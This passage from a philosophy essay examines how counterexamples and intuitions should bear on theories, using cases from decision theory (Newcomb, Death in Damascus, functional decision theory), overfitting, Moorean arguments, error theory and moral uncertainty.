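Suppose that survival is worth 100 and the predictions are 90 percent accurate. If the man decides on Damascus, Death is probably there, so going to Damascus has a causal value of 10 and going to Aleppo 90. If he switches to Aleppo, the values are reversed. Whichever city he decides on, he then has a reason to switch, so he can settle his deliberation only when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going to either one then has a causal value of 50. An evidentialist values each option at 10 and is indifferent between them. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) builds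 on a theory by Simon Huttegger in which deliberation leads the evidentialist and the causalist to the same verdicts.

Now suppose the man can pay 1 to choose the city by a coin toss that nobody can predict. He would survive half the time, so this option is worth 49. An evidentialist pays, since 49 is far better than 10. A causalist who has settled at even odds refuses, because each journey seems worth 50, even though he knows that he will die nine times in ten if he chooses for himself. Ahmed published a counterexample of this kind in 2014. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, conclude from it that causal theory defines too narrowly what depends on a person's decision.

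Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have proposed a similar case called the Frustrater. A person may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to thwart them has already filled the boxes. If the predictor expected them to take one of the boxes, the other contains $100. If the predictor expected them to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. Causal theory therefore never recommends the envelope, although people who take a box usually get nothing.

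Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (January 2025), suggests that taking the envelope is just a way of avoiding risk. Decision theorists were arguing about risk aversion before causal theory existed. Causalists who think risk aversion is rational can build it into their theory, and those who think it irrational can explain away the intuition as they already do in other cases. Solomon thinks this may also make the psychopath button somewhat less of a problem for causal theory. With the numbers above, Paul would refrain if he were cautious enough to treat a 5 percent chance of death as though it were more than 10 percent.

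The suggestion fits the Frustrater case better than the button case. If Paul began with a 0.1 percent chance of being a psychopath, he would have to exaggerate the risk a hundredfold. But if pressing still made him 95 percent sure that he was about to die, it would seem just as foolish as before. The intuition apparently depends on what he would learn from pressing, not on a general dislike of gambling.

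### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One argument against causal decision theory appeals to money instead of intuitions. When the predictor is 99 percent accurate, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, and the person choosing knows this. One-boxers ask why, if taking both boxes is rational, the people who do it end up poorer on average.

Causalists answer that the two groups had different opportunities. People who fly first class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but upgrading doesn't make anyone richer. Similarly, most two-boxers faced an empty opaque box and would have left with nothing if they had taken only that box. Evidentialists can reply that passengers already know how much money they have, so they learn nothing new about it from their choice of ticket, whereas a person facing the opaque box has no better evidence about its contents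 than their own choice.

This disagreement is about which comparisons are fair. A difference in wealth shows who chose better only if people's circumstances were the same except for their choices and whatever those choices made a difference to. If making a difference means causing, we have to compare people whose opaque boxes had the same contents, and in each of those groups the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. If it means providing evidence, we can compare everyone, and the one-boxers are much richer on average. The argument therefore begs the question against anyone who doesn't already accept the evidential reading. Causalists would also beg the question if they used the difference in opportunities to refute evidential theory. David Lewis, a causalist, thought the dispute had reached a standoff.

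The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation. Causalists can agree that anyone who expects to face the predictor should first cultivate a disposition to take one box, since this will cause the prediction they want. They still maintain that taking one box is irrational when the person comes to choose. On this view, Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrationality.

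Evidentialists do not always end up richer than causalists. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the causalists' answer but argues that the same kind of argument succeeds against evidential theory in a new problem he describes. A simpler example is the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains, a person who can already see what is in the second box learns nothing about it from their decision. Evidential theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, as causal theory does, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the second box empty.

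### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) aims to do better than both causal and evidential decision theory. It treats a person's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends whichever output would yield the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor worked out what the function would return, the prediction depends on the output, so the theory recommends taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, whether the person has the lesion does not depend on the output, so the theory recommends smoking.

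Defenders of functional decision theory also claim an advantage in a case of Parfit's. A driver who is good at reading people finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, and will take the hitchhiker to town only if the hitchhiker is going to pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker has nothing to gain from paying, and already knows about the rescue, so paying would be no further evidence of it. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory would therefore not pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert, while followers of functional decision theory would pay and so survive.

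Some people who take one box may already be reasoning like this. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed after some discussion that they would also take one box if both were transparent. Evidential theory recommends taking both boxes in that case, so the survey's 31 percent for one box may overstate support for the theory.

Functional theory also has counterintuitive implications. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, it recommends leaving the thousand even though the person can see both the million and the thousand. William MacAskill gave a more extreme case, in which a person must take one of two open boxes, the right-hand one for $100 or the left-hand one for free. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ times has put a bomb in the left-hand box if, and only if, the prediction was that the person would take the right-hand one. The person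 can see the bomb, but functional theory still recommends the left-hand box. A function that returns "left" leads to a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, and a function that returns "right" always costs $100, so "left" is the better output unless staying alive is worth more than $10²⁶.

Defenders of functional theory can say that people who would take the left-hand box hardly ever find a bomb in it, and nearly all of them save $100. But the person looking at the bomb knows they are in the exceptional case. A reader who thinks this person should pay the $100 has a reason to doubt the argument from wealth, even where it favours functional theory, because that argument, like this defence, judges an act by how well other people with the same disposition usually do.

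Functional theory is also harder to apply. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that applying evidential theory requires only observations of how similar people fared, while applying causal theory requires knowing what an intervention would change. Applying functional theory also requires knowing which other things in the world depend on the same function. In the psychopath case, Paul should refrain if psychopaths are simply people whose decision function returns "press", but he should apparently press if psychopathy is an independent condition, like the lesion. Applying the theory also involves supposing that a mathematical function had returned a different result. This is impossible, and it raises the same difficulty as asking how things would seem if a necessarily true moral theory were false.

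The verdicts compare as follows:

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both | One box |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Both | Both | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke | Smoke |
| Psychopath button | Refrain | Press at first, then undecided | Depends on the source of the correlation |
| Bomb | Pay $100 | Pay $100 | Take the bomb |

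Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory against another apparent counterexample, Murder Lesion, in which a lesion makes people likely both to shoot and to miss. They argue that the theory gives the right verdict once we spell out the case correctly. They may be right, but when a defender can choose how to spell out the dependence in each case, the theory's success in these cases is evidence for it only if the defender made that choice before consulting intuition.

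### Whether these intuitions are weaker evidence than moral ones

Nobody has much experience with reliable predictors. *How to not do decision theory backwards*, a forum post, argues that a verdict about a case involving one is a poor guide to what reflection will support, because people have had no feedback that could have made their judgments reliable. We can use the verdict to look for reasons, but should not count it as one. Horwich (1985) argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory either.

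Everyday experience could also have misled people in both directions. Acts that go with bad outcomes usually cause them, so a person who learned to avoid such acts might hesitate to smoke in the lesion case even if smoking were rational. Little in ordinary life depends on accurate predictions of our choices, so we may have learned to treat the contents of a closed box as unrelated to what we choose. If both explanations are plausible, we have less reason to trust the intuitions on either side.

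None of this makes moral intuitions more reliable, since people get no clearer feedback about whether pushing a man off a bridge is wrong and are more likely to be upset by the question. In the survey, however, opponents of pushing outnumbered supporters by more than two to one on the footbridge case, while the larger group on Newcomb's problem led by only eight percentage points. If agreement is some evidence of reliability, there is more such evidence for the footbridge verdict. But this compares only one pair of cases, and the verdict that Paul should not press the button may be as widely shared as many moral verdicts.

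Some philosophers have tried to argue without relying on verdicts about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Nielsen that only causal theory respects the value of information, and one by Bacon that only causal theory maximises the expectation of actual value. Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, thinks intuitions give no strong reason to prefer causal theory to his own theory, which evaluates dispositions. He recommends asking which theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality. These arguments also need support, because an evidentialist can deny that the quantity in Bacon's proof should guide action, and people may disagree about what the notion of rationality is for.

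*How to not do decision theory backwards* objects that reflective equilibrium still lets verdicts about cases directly justify principles. Anyone who accepts that objection needs some other ground for the principles, and the post allows that a person may simply find it clear that they should never choose a dominated option. But taking one box in Newcomb's problem is choosing a dominated option, so this principle is no more neutral than a verdict about the case.

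Egan's case has been useful even by the post's stricter standard, because it drew attention to a defect that causalists can recognise without trusting the intuition that Paul should refrain. Their theory can recommend an act and then advise against it as soon as the person has decided to perform it. Joyce, Arntzenius and Bales each responded with an account of how a rational person deliberates, a subject that the simple instruction to choose the act with the best expected effects had not fully covered.

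## Deciding whether to reject, amend or accept the theory

By this stage, a philosopher knows what a theory implies, how far to trust the intuitions against it, and what its main rivals imply. They can reject the theory, amend it, accept the unwelcome implication, suspend judgment, or divide their confidence between the theory and its rivals. To choose well, they have to weigh the counterexamples together with everything else that bears on whether the theory is true.

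### Adding up a theory's costs

Weatherson proposes four criteria for judging a philosophical theory:

- *Few and weak counterexamples.* A theory can correct some of our intuitions but not most of them. The theory that everyone who exists knows every truth is perfectly systematic, but it conflicts with nearly everything we think about knowledge.
- *No unacceptable theoretical consequences.* Prospect theory describes how people actually make decisions. As a theory of *good* decisions, it would match intuition in more cases than its standard rivals, but the best option would then depend on how someone had described the choice.
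- *Theoretical significance.* The theory should use concepts that group things by important similarities. This is why we no longer classify whales as fish.
- *Simplicity.* Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act, such as scratching one's head, was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's simpler view is that the act is voluntary, and that it sounds odd to say so only because people seldom call an act voluntary unless they suspect something is wrong with it.

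The justified true belief analysis of knowledge does badly on the first criterion. Weatherson thinks it seems to do better than its rivals on the other three, so he does not rule it out. But he gives no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, and the result can depend on their weights, as it did in the formal model of reflective equilibrium.

David Lewis described this kind of weighing as measuring a price. He thought that philosophers hardly ever refute a theory conclusively, but that their arguments show the price of keeping it. Lewis believed that every way the world could have been is the way some other world really is, and that those worlds are as real as ours. He admitted that this conflicts badly with common sense and counted this against the theory, but he thought that what the theory explained about possibility and necessity outweighed the conflict.

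Tallant's *Metaphysics, Intuitions and Physics* describes the method metaphysicians have taken from Lewis. They work out several consistent theories, count simplicity and explanatory power in a theory's favour and ad hoc or counterintuitive features against it, and choose the theory that does best overall. Ned Markosian drew up a table of advantages and disadvantages for theories about when several objects make up a further object. Seven of the sixteen advantages he lists are that a theory fits some intuition.

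Describing a theory's counterintuitive implications as prices can mislead in two ways. First, it makes the surgeon and footbridge cases look like two separate costs of utilitarianism, although they provide much of the same evidence. Second, a buyer can decide that a high price is worth paying, but a counterintuitive implication is evidence that the theory is false, and a utilitarian's willingness to accept the implication does not make it more likely to be true.

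### Amending a theory without overfitting

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, warns that philosophers who keep amending theories repeat a mistake that scientists have learned to avoid. Amending a theory can look like the easiest option because the new version keeps the old one's successes and loses its worst verdict.

Suppose that a quantity *y* is always equal to *x*, and that a scientist measures it at four points. The first three measurements are correct, giving 0, 1 and 2, but at *x* = 3 the scientist records 4 by mistake. Two formulas for the results are:

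curve: *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)/6

straight line: *y* = 1.3*x* − 0.2

The curve passes through all four points, while the best-fitting straight line misses all of them. At *x* = 6, where the true value is 6, the line gives 7.6 and the curve gives 26. The curve does worse because it fits the mistaken measurement exactly. Scientists call this overfitting. For any set of measurements at different values of *x*, some formula with as many adjustable numbers as there are measurements fits them all perfectly, so a perfect fit is no sign that such a formula is correct.

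Williamson thinks work on the analysis of knowledge shows the same symptoms. Philosophers added an "or" when a counterexample showed that an analysis was too strong, and an "and" when one showed that it was too weak. The next counterexample refuted the longer version. The analyses became so complicated that ordinary speakers would struggle to understand them, although they were supposed to capture what those speakers mean by "know".

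Williamson does not conclude that philosophers should have kept the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who blames our verdicts about Gettier cases on a mental shortcut has to identify the shortcut, give independent evidence that we use it, show that it produces those verdicts, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt to do this. He also has objections to the analysis that do not depend on Gettier cases. For example, we say that animals and small children know things, but it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. Because several kinds of evidence count against the analysis, one mistaken intuition would not undo his case for rejecting it.

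Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, extends the warning to ethics and argues that moral philosophers do too little to guard against the problem. A possible example is Kamm's principle about when one may kill a smaller number of people to save a larger number. Roughly, it permits the killing if the same act kills and saves, or if the killing is a "noncausal flip-side" of the saving, but not if the killing is merely a means of causing the saving. The principle gives the usual verdicts about the switch and the footbridge. Cowie (2023), in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, follows Shelly Kagan in asking why anyone should think this distinction morally important. He suspects that any principle that fits all our verdicts about trolleys will rely on a distinction we would otherwise call irrelevant.

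In *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, Kahn replies that most people have no intuition about such a technical distinction, rather than an intuition that it is irrelevant. If the principle fits the cases, Kahn takes the fit as evidence that the distinction tracks something important. This is a fair reply to Cowie, but the fit is much better evidence if the principle also has plausible implications for cases that Kamm did not use to construct it.

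The comparison with science has limits. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that simplicity protects scientists against random errors, whereas the errors in unreliable intuitions are usually systematic. If all four measurements in the example had been 1 too high, a straight line would have fitted them perfectly and given the wrong value everywhere. A bias that distorts only some of our verdicts might still produce a conflict with a simple theory. But a real moral difference between the cases would produce the same conflict, so the philosopher needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

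Moral truth may also be complicated. W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* uses Bayes' theorem to explain when a simple theory can be more likely to be true than one that fits our judgments better.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that someone judges twenty kinds of act, such as lying and injuring people, and that each judgment has a 90 percent chance of being correct. According to a pluralist theory like Ross's, any combination of the twenty might be wrong, and we can treat all 2²⁰ combinations (about a million) as equally likely. According to a simple theory, acts are wrong if and only if they have a certain feature, and there are twenty equally likely candidates for that feature. If the best candidate conflicts with *k* of the person's judgments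 and the other candidates fit far worse, the probability of their making exactly those judgments is

1/2²⁰ if the pluralist theory is true, and

about (1/20) × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ × 0.1ᵏ if the simple theory is true.

| Judgments that conflict with the simple theory | Theory that the judgments favour |
|---|---|
| 2 | Simple, by about 79 to 1 |
| 3 | Simple, by about 9 to 1 |
| 4 | Neither |
| 5 | Pluralist, by about 9 to 1 |

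The simple theory can survive three conflicts here because one feature would have been very unlikely to match the other seventeen judgments by chance. But if the judgments were 99 percent reliable, three conflicts would favour the pluralist theory by more than 20 to 1. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which McIntyre would deny. Someone who shares Ross's expectations can also start with a strong preference for the pluralist theory. Zhao adds that the argument requires moral truths to exist, since it is about which theory is more likely to be true.

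Amending a theory is reasonable if the new clause is supported by something besides the counterexample, and if the amended theory also does well in cases its author did not have in mind. The phrase "given that one does A" in Huemer's principle about combining wrong acts meets the first condition. It deals with the case of the two drugs, and it makes sense in general because an act's effects often depend on what else the agent does. A utilitarian who merely adds "except on footbridges" has no reason for the exception besides the footbridge case, and will need another exception for the surgeon case.

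### Rejecting a theory because of one implication

Some philosophers reject a theory because of a single implication, without saying what is wrong with the arguments in its favour. Their model is G. E. Moore's reply to philosophers who doubted that the external world exists. Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here another, and concluded that the external world exists. In discussing a sceptical argument of Bertrand Russell's, he said he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than that any one of the argument's four assumptions was true. Someone who gives a Moorean argument trusts the verdict more than the premises that count against it. A critic of utilitarianism can likewise say they are surer that pushing the man is wrong than that every premise in the argument for utilitarianism is true.

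The critic's position is stronger when that argument has many premises. Five independent premises held at 0.9 each give a conjunction of 0.9⁵, or only 0.59. Suppose that the verdict about the footbridge, judged on its own evidence, has a probability of 0.95, and that the five premises together imply that it is false. The premises and the verdict cannot all be true, which leaves three possibilities:

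| Are all five premises true? | Is the verdict true? | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.59 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 |
| No | Yes | 0.41 × 0.95 ≈ 0.39 |
| No | No | 0.41 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02 |

The probability that all the premises are true is therefore about 0.03/0.44, or 7 percent. If each premise had started at 99 percent, it would be 49 percent. If the five premises were either all true or all false, the probability that all are true would start at 90 percent and fall to 31 percent.

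McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, accepts that confidence in a claim is some evidence for it, but denies that people should simply believe whatever they are most confident of, since they can be irrationally confident. The 0.95 therefore has to reflect how well supported the verdict is, and confidence is only one sign of that. He suggests five signs to look for when comparing a verdict with a theory that contradicts it:

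1. People are much more confident of the verdict than of the theory.
2. Hardly anyone believes the theory except philosophers.
3. Accepting the theory would mean giving up many different kinds of belief.
4. The theory conflicts with our most trusted ways of finding things out, such as perception and science.
5. Nobody has a credible debunking explanation of the verdict.

Moore's appeal to his hands does very well by these standards. It is a much weaker objection to say that physics must be wrong about a brick being mostly empty space because the brick is obviously solid. Accepting the physics requires only a small change in our beliefs, the science behind it is successful, and it is easy to see how people might confuse being solid with having no visible holes.

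McPherson then considers moral error theory, the view that nothing has any moral properties, so every moral claim is mistaken. A Moorean replies that torturing children for fun is wrong, and that error theory is therefore false. We are extremely confident that such torture is wrong, but many people who have never studied philosophy doubt that there are moral truths, and error theory would leave perception, physics and most of our other beliefs untouched. Moral beliefs also have many candidate debunking explanations, such as the pressure to justify one's own behaviour or the influence of powerful groups. (McPherson also cites the effect of disgust, which later research has not supported.) He concludes that Moorean arguments are much less promising in ethics than they were for Moore, although they may still defeat a weak argument.

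Huemer defends the Moorean reply to error theory by saying that reflective equilibrium is very unlikely to lead anyone to give up all their moral beliefs at once. McPherson answers that a stubborn believer in astrology could defend astrology the same way.

Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, disagrees, arguing that some moral claims are better supported than the combined premises of any sceptical argument against them. The thesis *Metaethical Mooreanism* argues similarly that evolutionary debunking arguments need so many controversial premises that, together, these premises are less credible than the moral claims they threaten. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a debunking explanation as established merely because it is credible. But it works better for claims like the one about torture than for the footbridge verdict, which many philosophers do not accept.

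It is weaker still when people have a stake in the verdict. In *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, McPherson considers a meat-eater who is more certain that eating meat is permissible than that the premises of the best arguments for vegetarianism are true. Reasoning from that certainty has the same form as Moore's argument. But most people enjoy meat, so they might well be confident that eating it is permissible even if it were not.

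### Whether error theory's implications refute it

Cowie defends error theory against the Moorean reply by comparing it with its rivals. If the theory is true, it is not true that the Holocaust was wrong. This does not mean that the Holocaust was permissible, because permissibility is also a moral property, and the theory holds that nothing has moral properties. Cowie admits that the implication is still troubling, but he argues that trolley cases and the impossibility theorems show that everyone who believes in moral truths must also accept some troubling claims. He says that error theory may be a bit worse in this respect but is better in others, since its defenders need not explain what moral facts are or how we could know them.

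Kahn replies that these conflicts with ordinary moral belief are far from equally serious. People ordinarily make many moral judgments about the Holocaust and none about elaborate trolley cases. Faced with an impossibility theorem, other philosophers also have to give up only one of several plausible claims about which populations are better, whereas an error theorist has to give up every claim that one population is better than another. Kahn is right that error theory conflicts much more severely with what we believe about morality. Kahn leaves open whether that is a sufficient reason to reject it, which depends on how strong the arguments for it are.

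### Refusing to follow an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a more defiant attitude in his 2022 review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. After discussing an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, Alexander wrote that if someone proved that his principles had a horrible implication, he would switch to other principles. If he could find none without such an implication, he would refuse to extend his principles that far. He imagined a series of changes to the world, each an obvious improvement, that ended with seagulls pecking out his eyes. He said he would refuse the first change.

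A person can reasonably find every step of a long argument plausible and still think it probably contains a mistake they cannot find. The sixteen rounds that led from a thousand excellent lives to a vast population at a welfare of about 1 contain 32 comparisons. If each had an independent 98 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be only 52 percent. But the comparisons are not independent. Sixteen rely on the principle that adding people with good lives does not make things worse, and the other sixteen on the principle that it is better to level people up to a higher average. If each principle has a 98 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 32 comparisons are correct is about 96 percent. The length of this argument is therefore no reason to distrust it. Someone who refuses its conclusion has to doubt one of the two principles or transitivity.

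Refusing the *first* change is also hard to justify unless accepting it would make the later ones unavoidable. If Alexander could stop at any time, he would do better to accept the changes that improve the world and stop before the seagulls arrive. His policy might prevent their arrival, but it gives him no way to tell which comparison is false.

The most serious problem is that other people can also refuse to follow good arguments. Weatherson points out that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. A slaveholder could have said that if his principles turned out to imply that slavery was wrong, he would find other principles. Alexander could answer that his own verdict is about a far more obvious horror and doesn't serve his interests at anyone else's expense. This is a good answer, but in giving it he is arguing that his verdict is reliable and no longer refusing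 to argue. Until Alexander decides which step to give up, he should also stop relying on the same principles in arguments whose conclusions he likes.

### Accepting the implication or suspending judgment

We can reasonably accept an implication when the theory has strong support apart from the case, its best rivals have implications at least as hard to believe, and there is a good explanation of why the implication would seem false even if it were true. Grice's view of head-scratching meets the last condition particularly well, because his explanation relied on general facts about conversation that we already had reason to believe. A utilitarian who accepts that it is right to push the man has a harder task, because the explanations of the footbridge intuition rest on disputed evidence and the case for utilitarianism depends partly on other intuitions.

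Sometimes the considerations on each side are too evenly matched to support either conclusion. Many people find it intuitively obvious that nobody can *know* in advance that a particular ticket in a fair lottery will lose, however long the odds. Weatherson agrees that this seems true, but thinks it sensible to suspend judgment. A philosopher who does so can treat the case as an anomaly, as physicists treated Mercury's orbit before Einstein, and return to it if a rival theory explains it.

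Suspending judgment is easiest when no decision depends on the answer. A government choosing a climate policy, for example, has to act on some view about the value of future people, even if its members do not know which view is true.

### Dividing one's confidence

A person who cannot settle on one theory can give some probability to each of several. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask how such a person should act. They imagine Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on either a pleasant meal out or bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about the nets but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

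One suggestion is that she should act on the theory she thinks most likely. Greaves and Ord object that if her favourite theory has a probability of only 10 percent, she might choose an option that she is 90 percent sure is much worse than another. Her choice would also depend on how she counts theories, because she could divide her favourite theory into several slightly different versions, none of which would then be the most likely.

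Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected moral value. The expected moral value of an option is the sum, over all the theories, of each theory's probability multiplied by the value that the option has if the theory is true. Suppose that someone has 5 percent confidence in a view on which an act brings a gain of *N*, and 95 percent confidence in a view on which it brings a loss of 1,000. The act then has an expected moral value of

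0.05 × *N* − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0.05*N* − 950,

which is positive once *N* exceeds 19,000. A theory that the person almost certainly rejects can therefore decide what they should do, if enough is at stake according to that theory.

In population ethics, this happens systematically. Suppose that *n* people have a welfare of 100, and we can add one person with a welfare of 40. This raises total welfare by 40 however many people there are, but reduces the average by 60/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. Suppose also that someone has 5 percent confidence in the total view and 95 percent in the average view, and treats one point of average welfare as equal in value to a million points of total welfare. Adding the person still has positive expected moral value once the population is above 28.5 million. A different exchange rate or a lower confidence in the total view would change that threshold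 but not remove it.

Greaves and Ord prove similar results for reducing the risk of human extinction and for settling other planets. When enough people are at stake, maximising expected moral value agrees with the total view against the average view and several others, however low one's confidence in the total view, as long as it is above zero. (If someone also gives some probability to theories with a positive critical level, the theory that prevails has a critical level equal to the weighted average of all of them, with the total view's counted as zero.)

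They argue that real populations may well be large enough for this to matter. Suppose humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and everyone alive today could give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, the expected gain is equivalent to 700 million lives and the loss to seven million, so the net gain is 99 times the loss. On a view that counts only people who already exist, there is only the loss. Making the sacrifice has the higher expected moral value if a person's confidence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their confidence in the other view.

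Such calculations assume that we can compare amounts of value across theories. Greaves and Ord compare a population of four people at a welfare of 50 with one of sixteen people at 25. The second has a total 200 higher and an average 25 lower. Someone equally confident in the total and average theories, who counts a point of average welfare the same as a point of total welfare, should prefer the larger population. If they measure average welfare in units a million times smaller, the preference reverses, and neither theory specifies which units are correct. One solution is to assume that both theories assign the same value to benefits to people who already exist, as the extinction example does. Another is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence at the same level of confidence, but a theory with low probability is then much less likely to determine the choice.

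The more familiar objection is that the method gives wild ideas too much influence. A tiny probability that it is extremely good to set cats on fire shouldn't affect what anyone does. The same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. In Nick Bostrom's example of Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed mugger promises any finite reward you name in return for your wallet. However little you trust him, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation.

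Greaves and Ord think we should modify the method for extremely small probabilities rather than abandon it. People sensibly insure their houses although they will probably never make a claim. Greaves and Ord think nobody who knows the literature should give the total view a probability below about 1 percent, so it is more like the risk of a fire than the mugger's promise. But they admit that their method also recommends something very close to the Repugnant Conclusion to anyone who gives the total view any probability at all, and that this is a much more plausible reason to reject the method.

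That last argument is itself an argument to absurdity, and a defender of the method can reply in the usual ways, for instance by pointing out that the conclusion is less repugnant as advice to someone who is uncertain than as a claim about which population is better. Whatever one thinks of the method, rejecting a theory is a different decision from ignoring it in practice. A critic who lowers their confidence in the total view to 5 percent because of the Repugnant Conclusion has good grounds for saying that the view is probably false, but not yet for acting as though it were certainly false.

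### A checklist for judging someone else's rejection of a theory

- Is the author claiming that the theory is false, that a particular rival is better, or that nobody should act on it? Each claim needs a different argument.
- Does the theory imply the verdict in the case as described, or only with the help of an assumption that its defenders reject?
- How likely would people be to have the intuition if the theory were true?
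- What happens when someone puts the same objection to the theory that the author prefers?
- If the author cites several counterexamples, could a single mistake explain all the intuitions behind them?
- If the author amends the theory, what supports the new clause apart from the case that prompted it?
- If the author relies on being certain of the verdict, could a believer in astrology or a defender of slavery have argued in the same way?
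- How much confidence in the theory should remain, and would that be enough to affect any decision?
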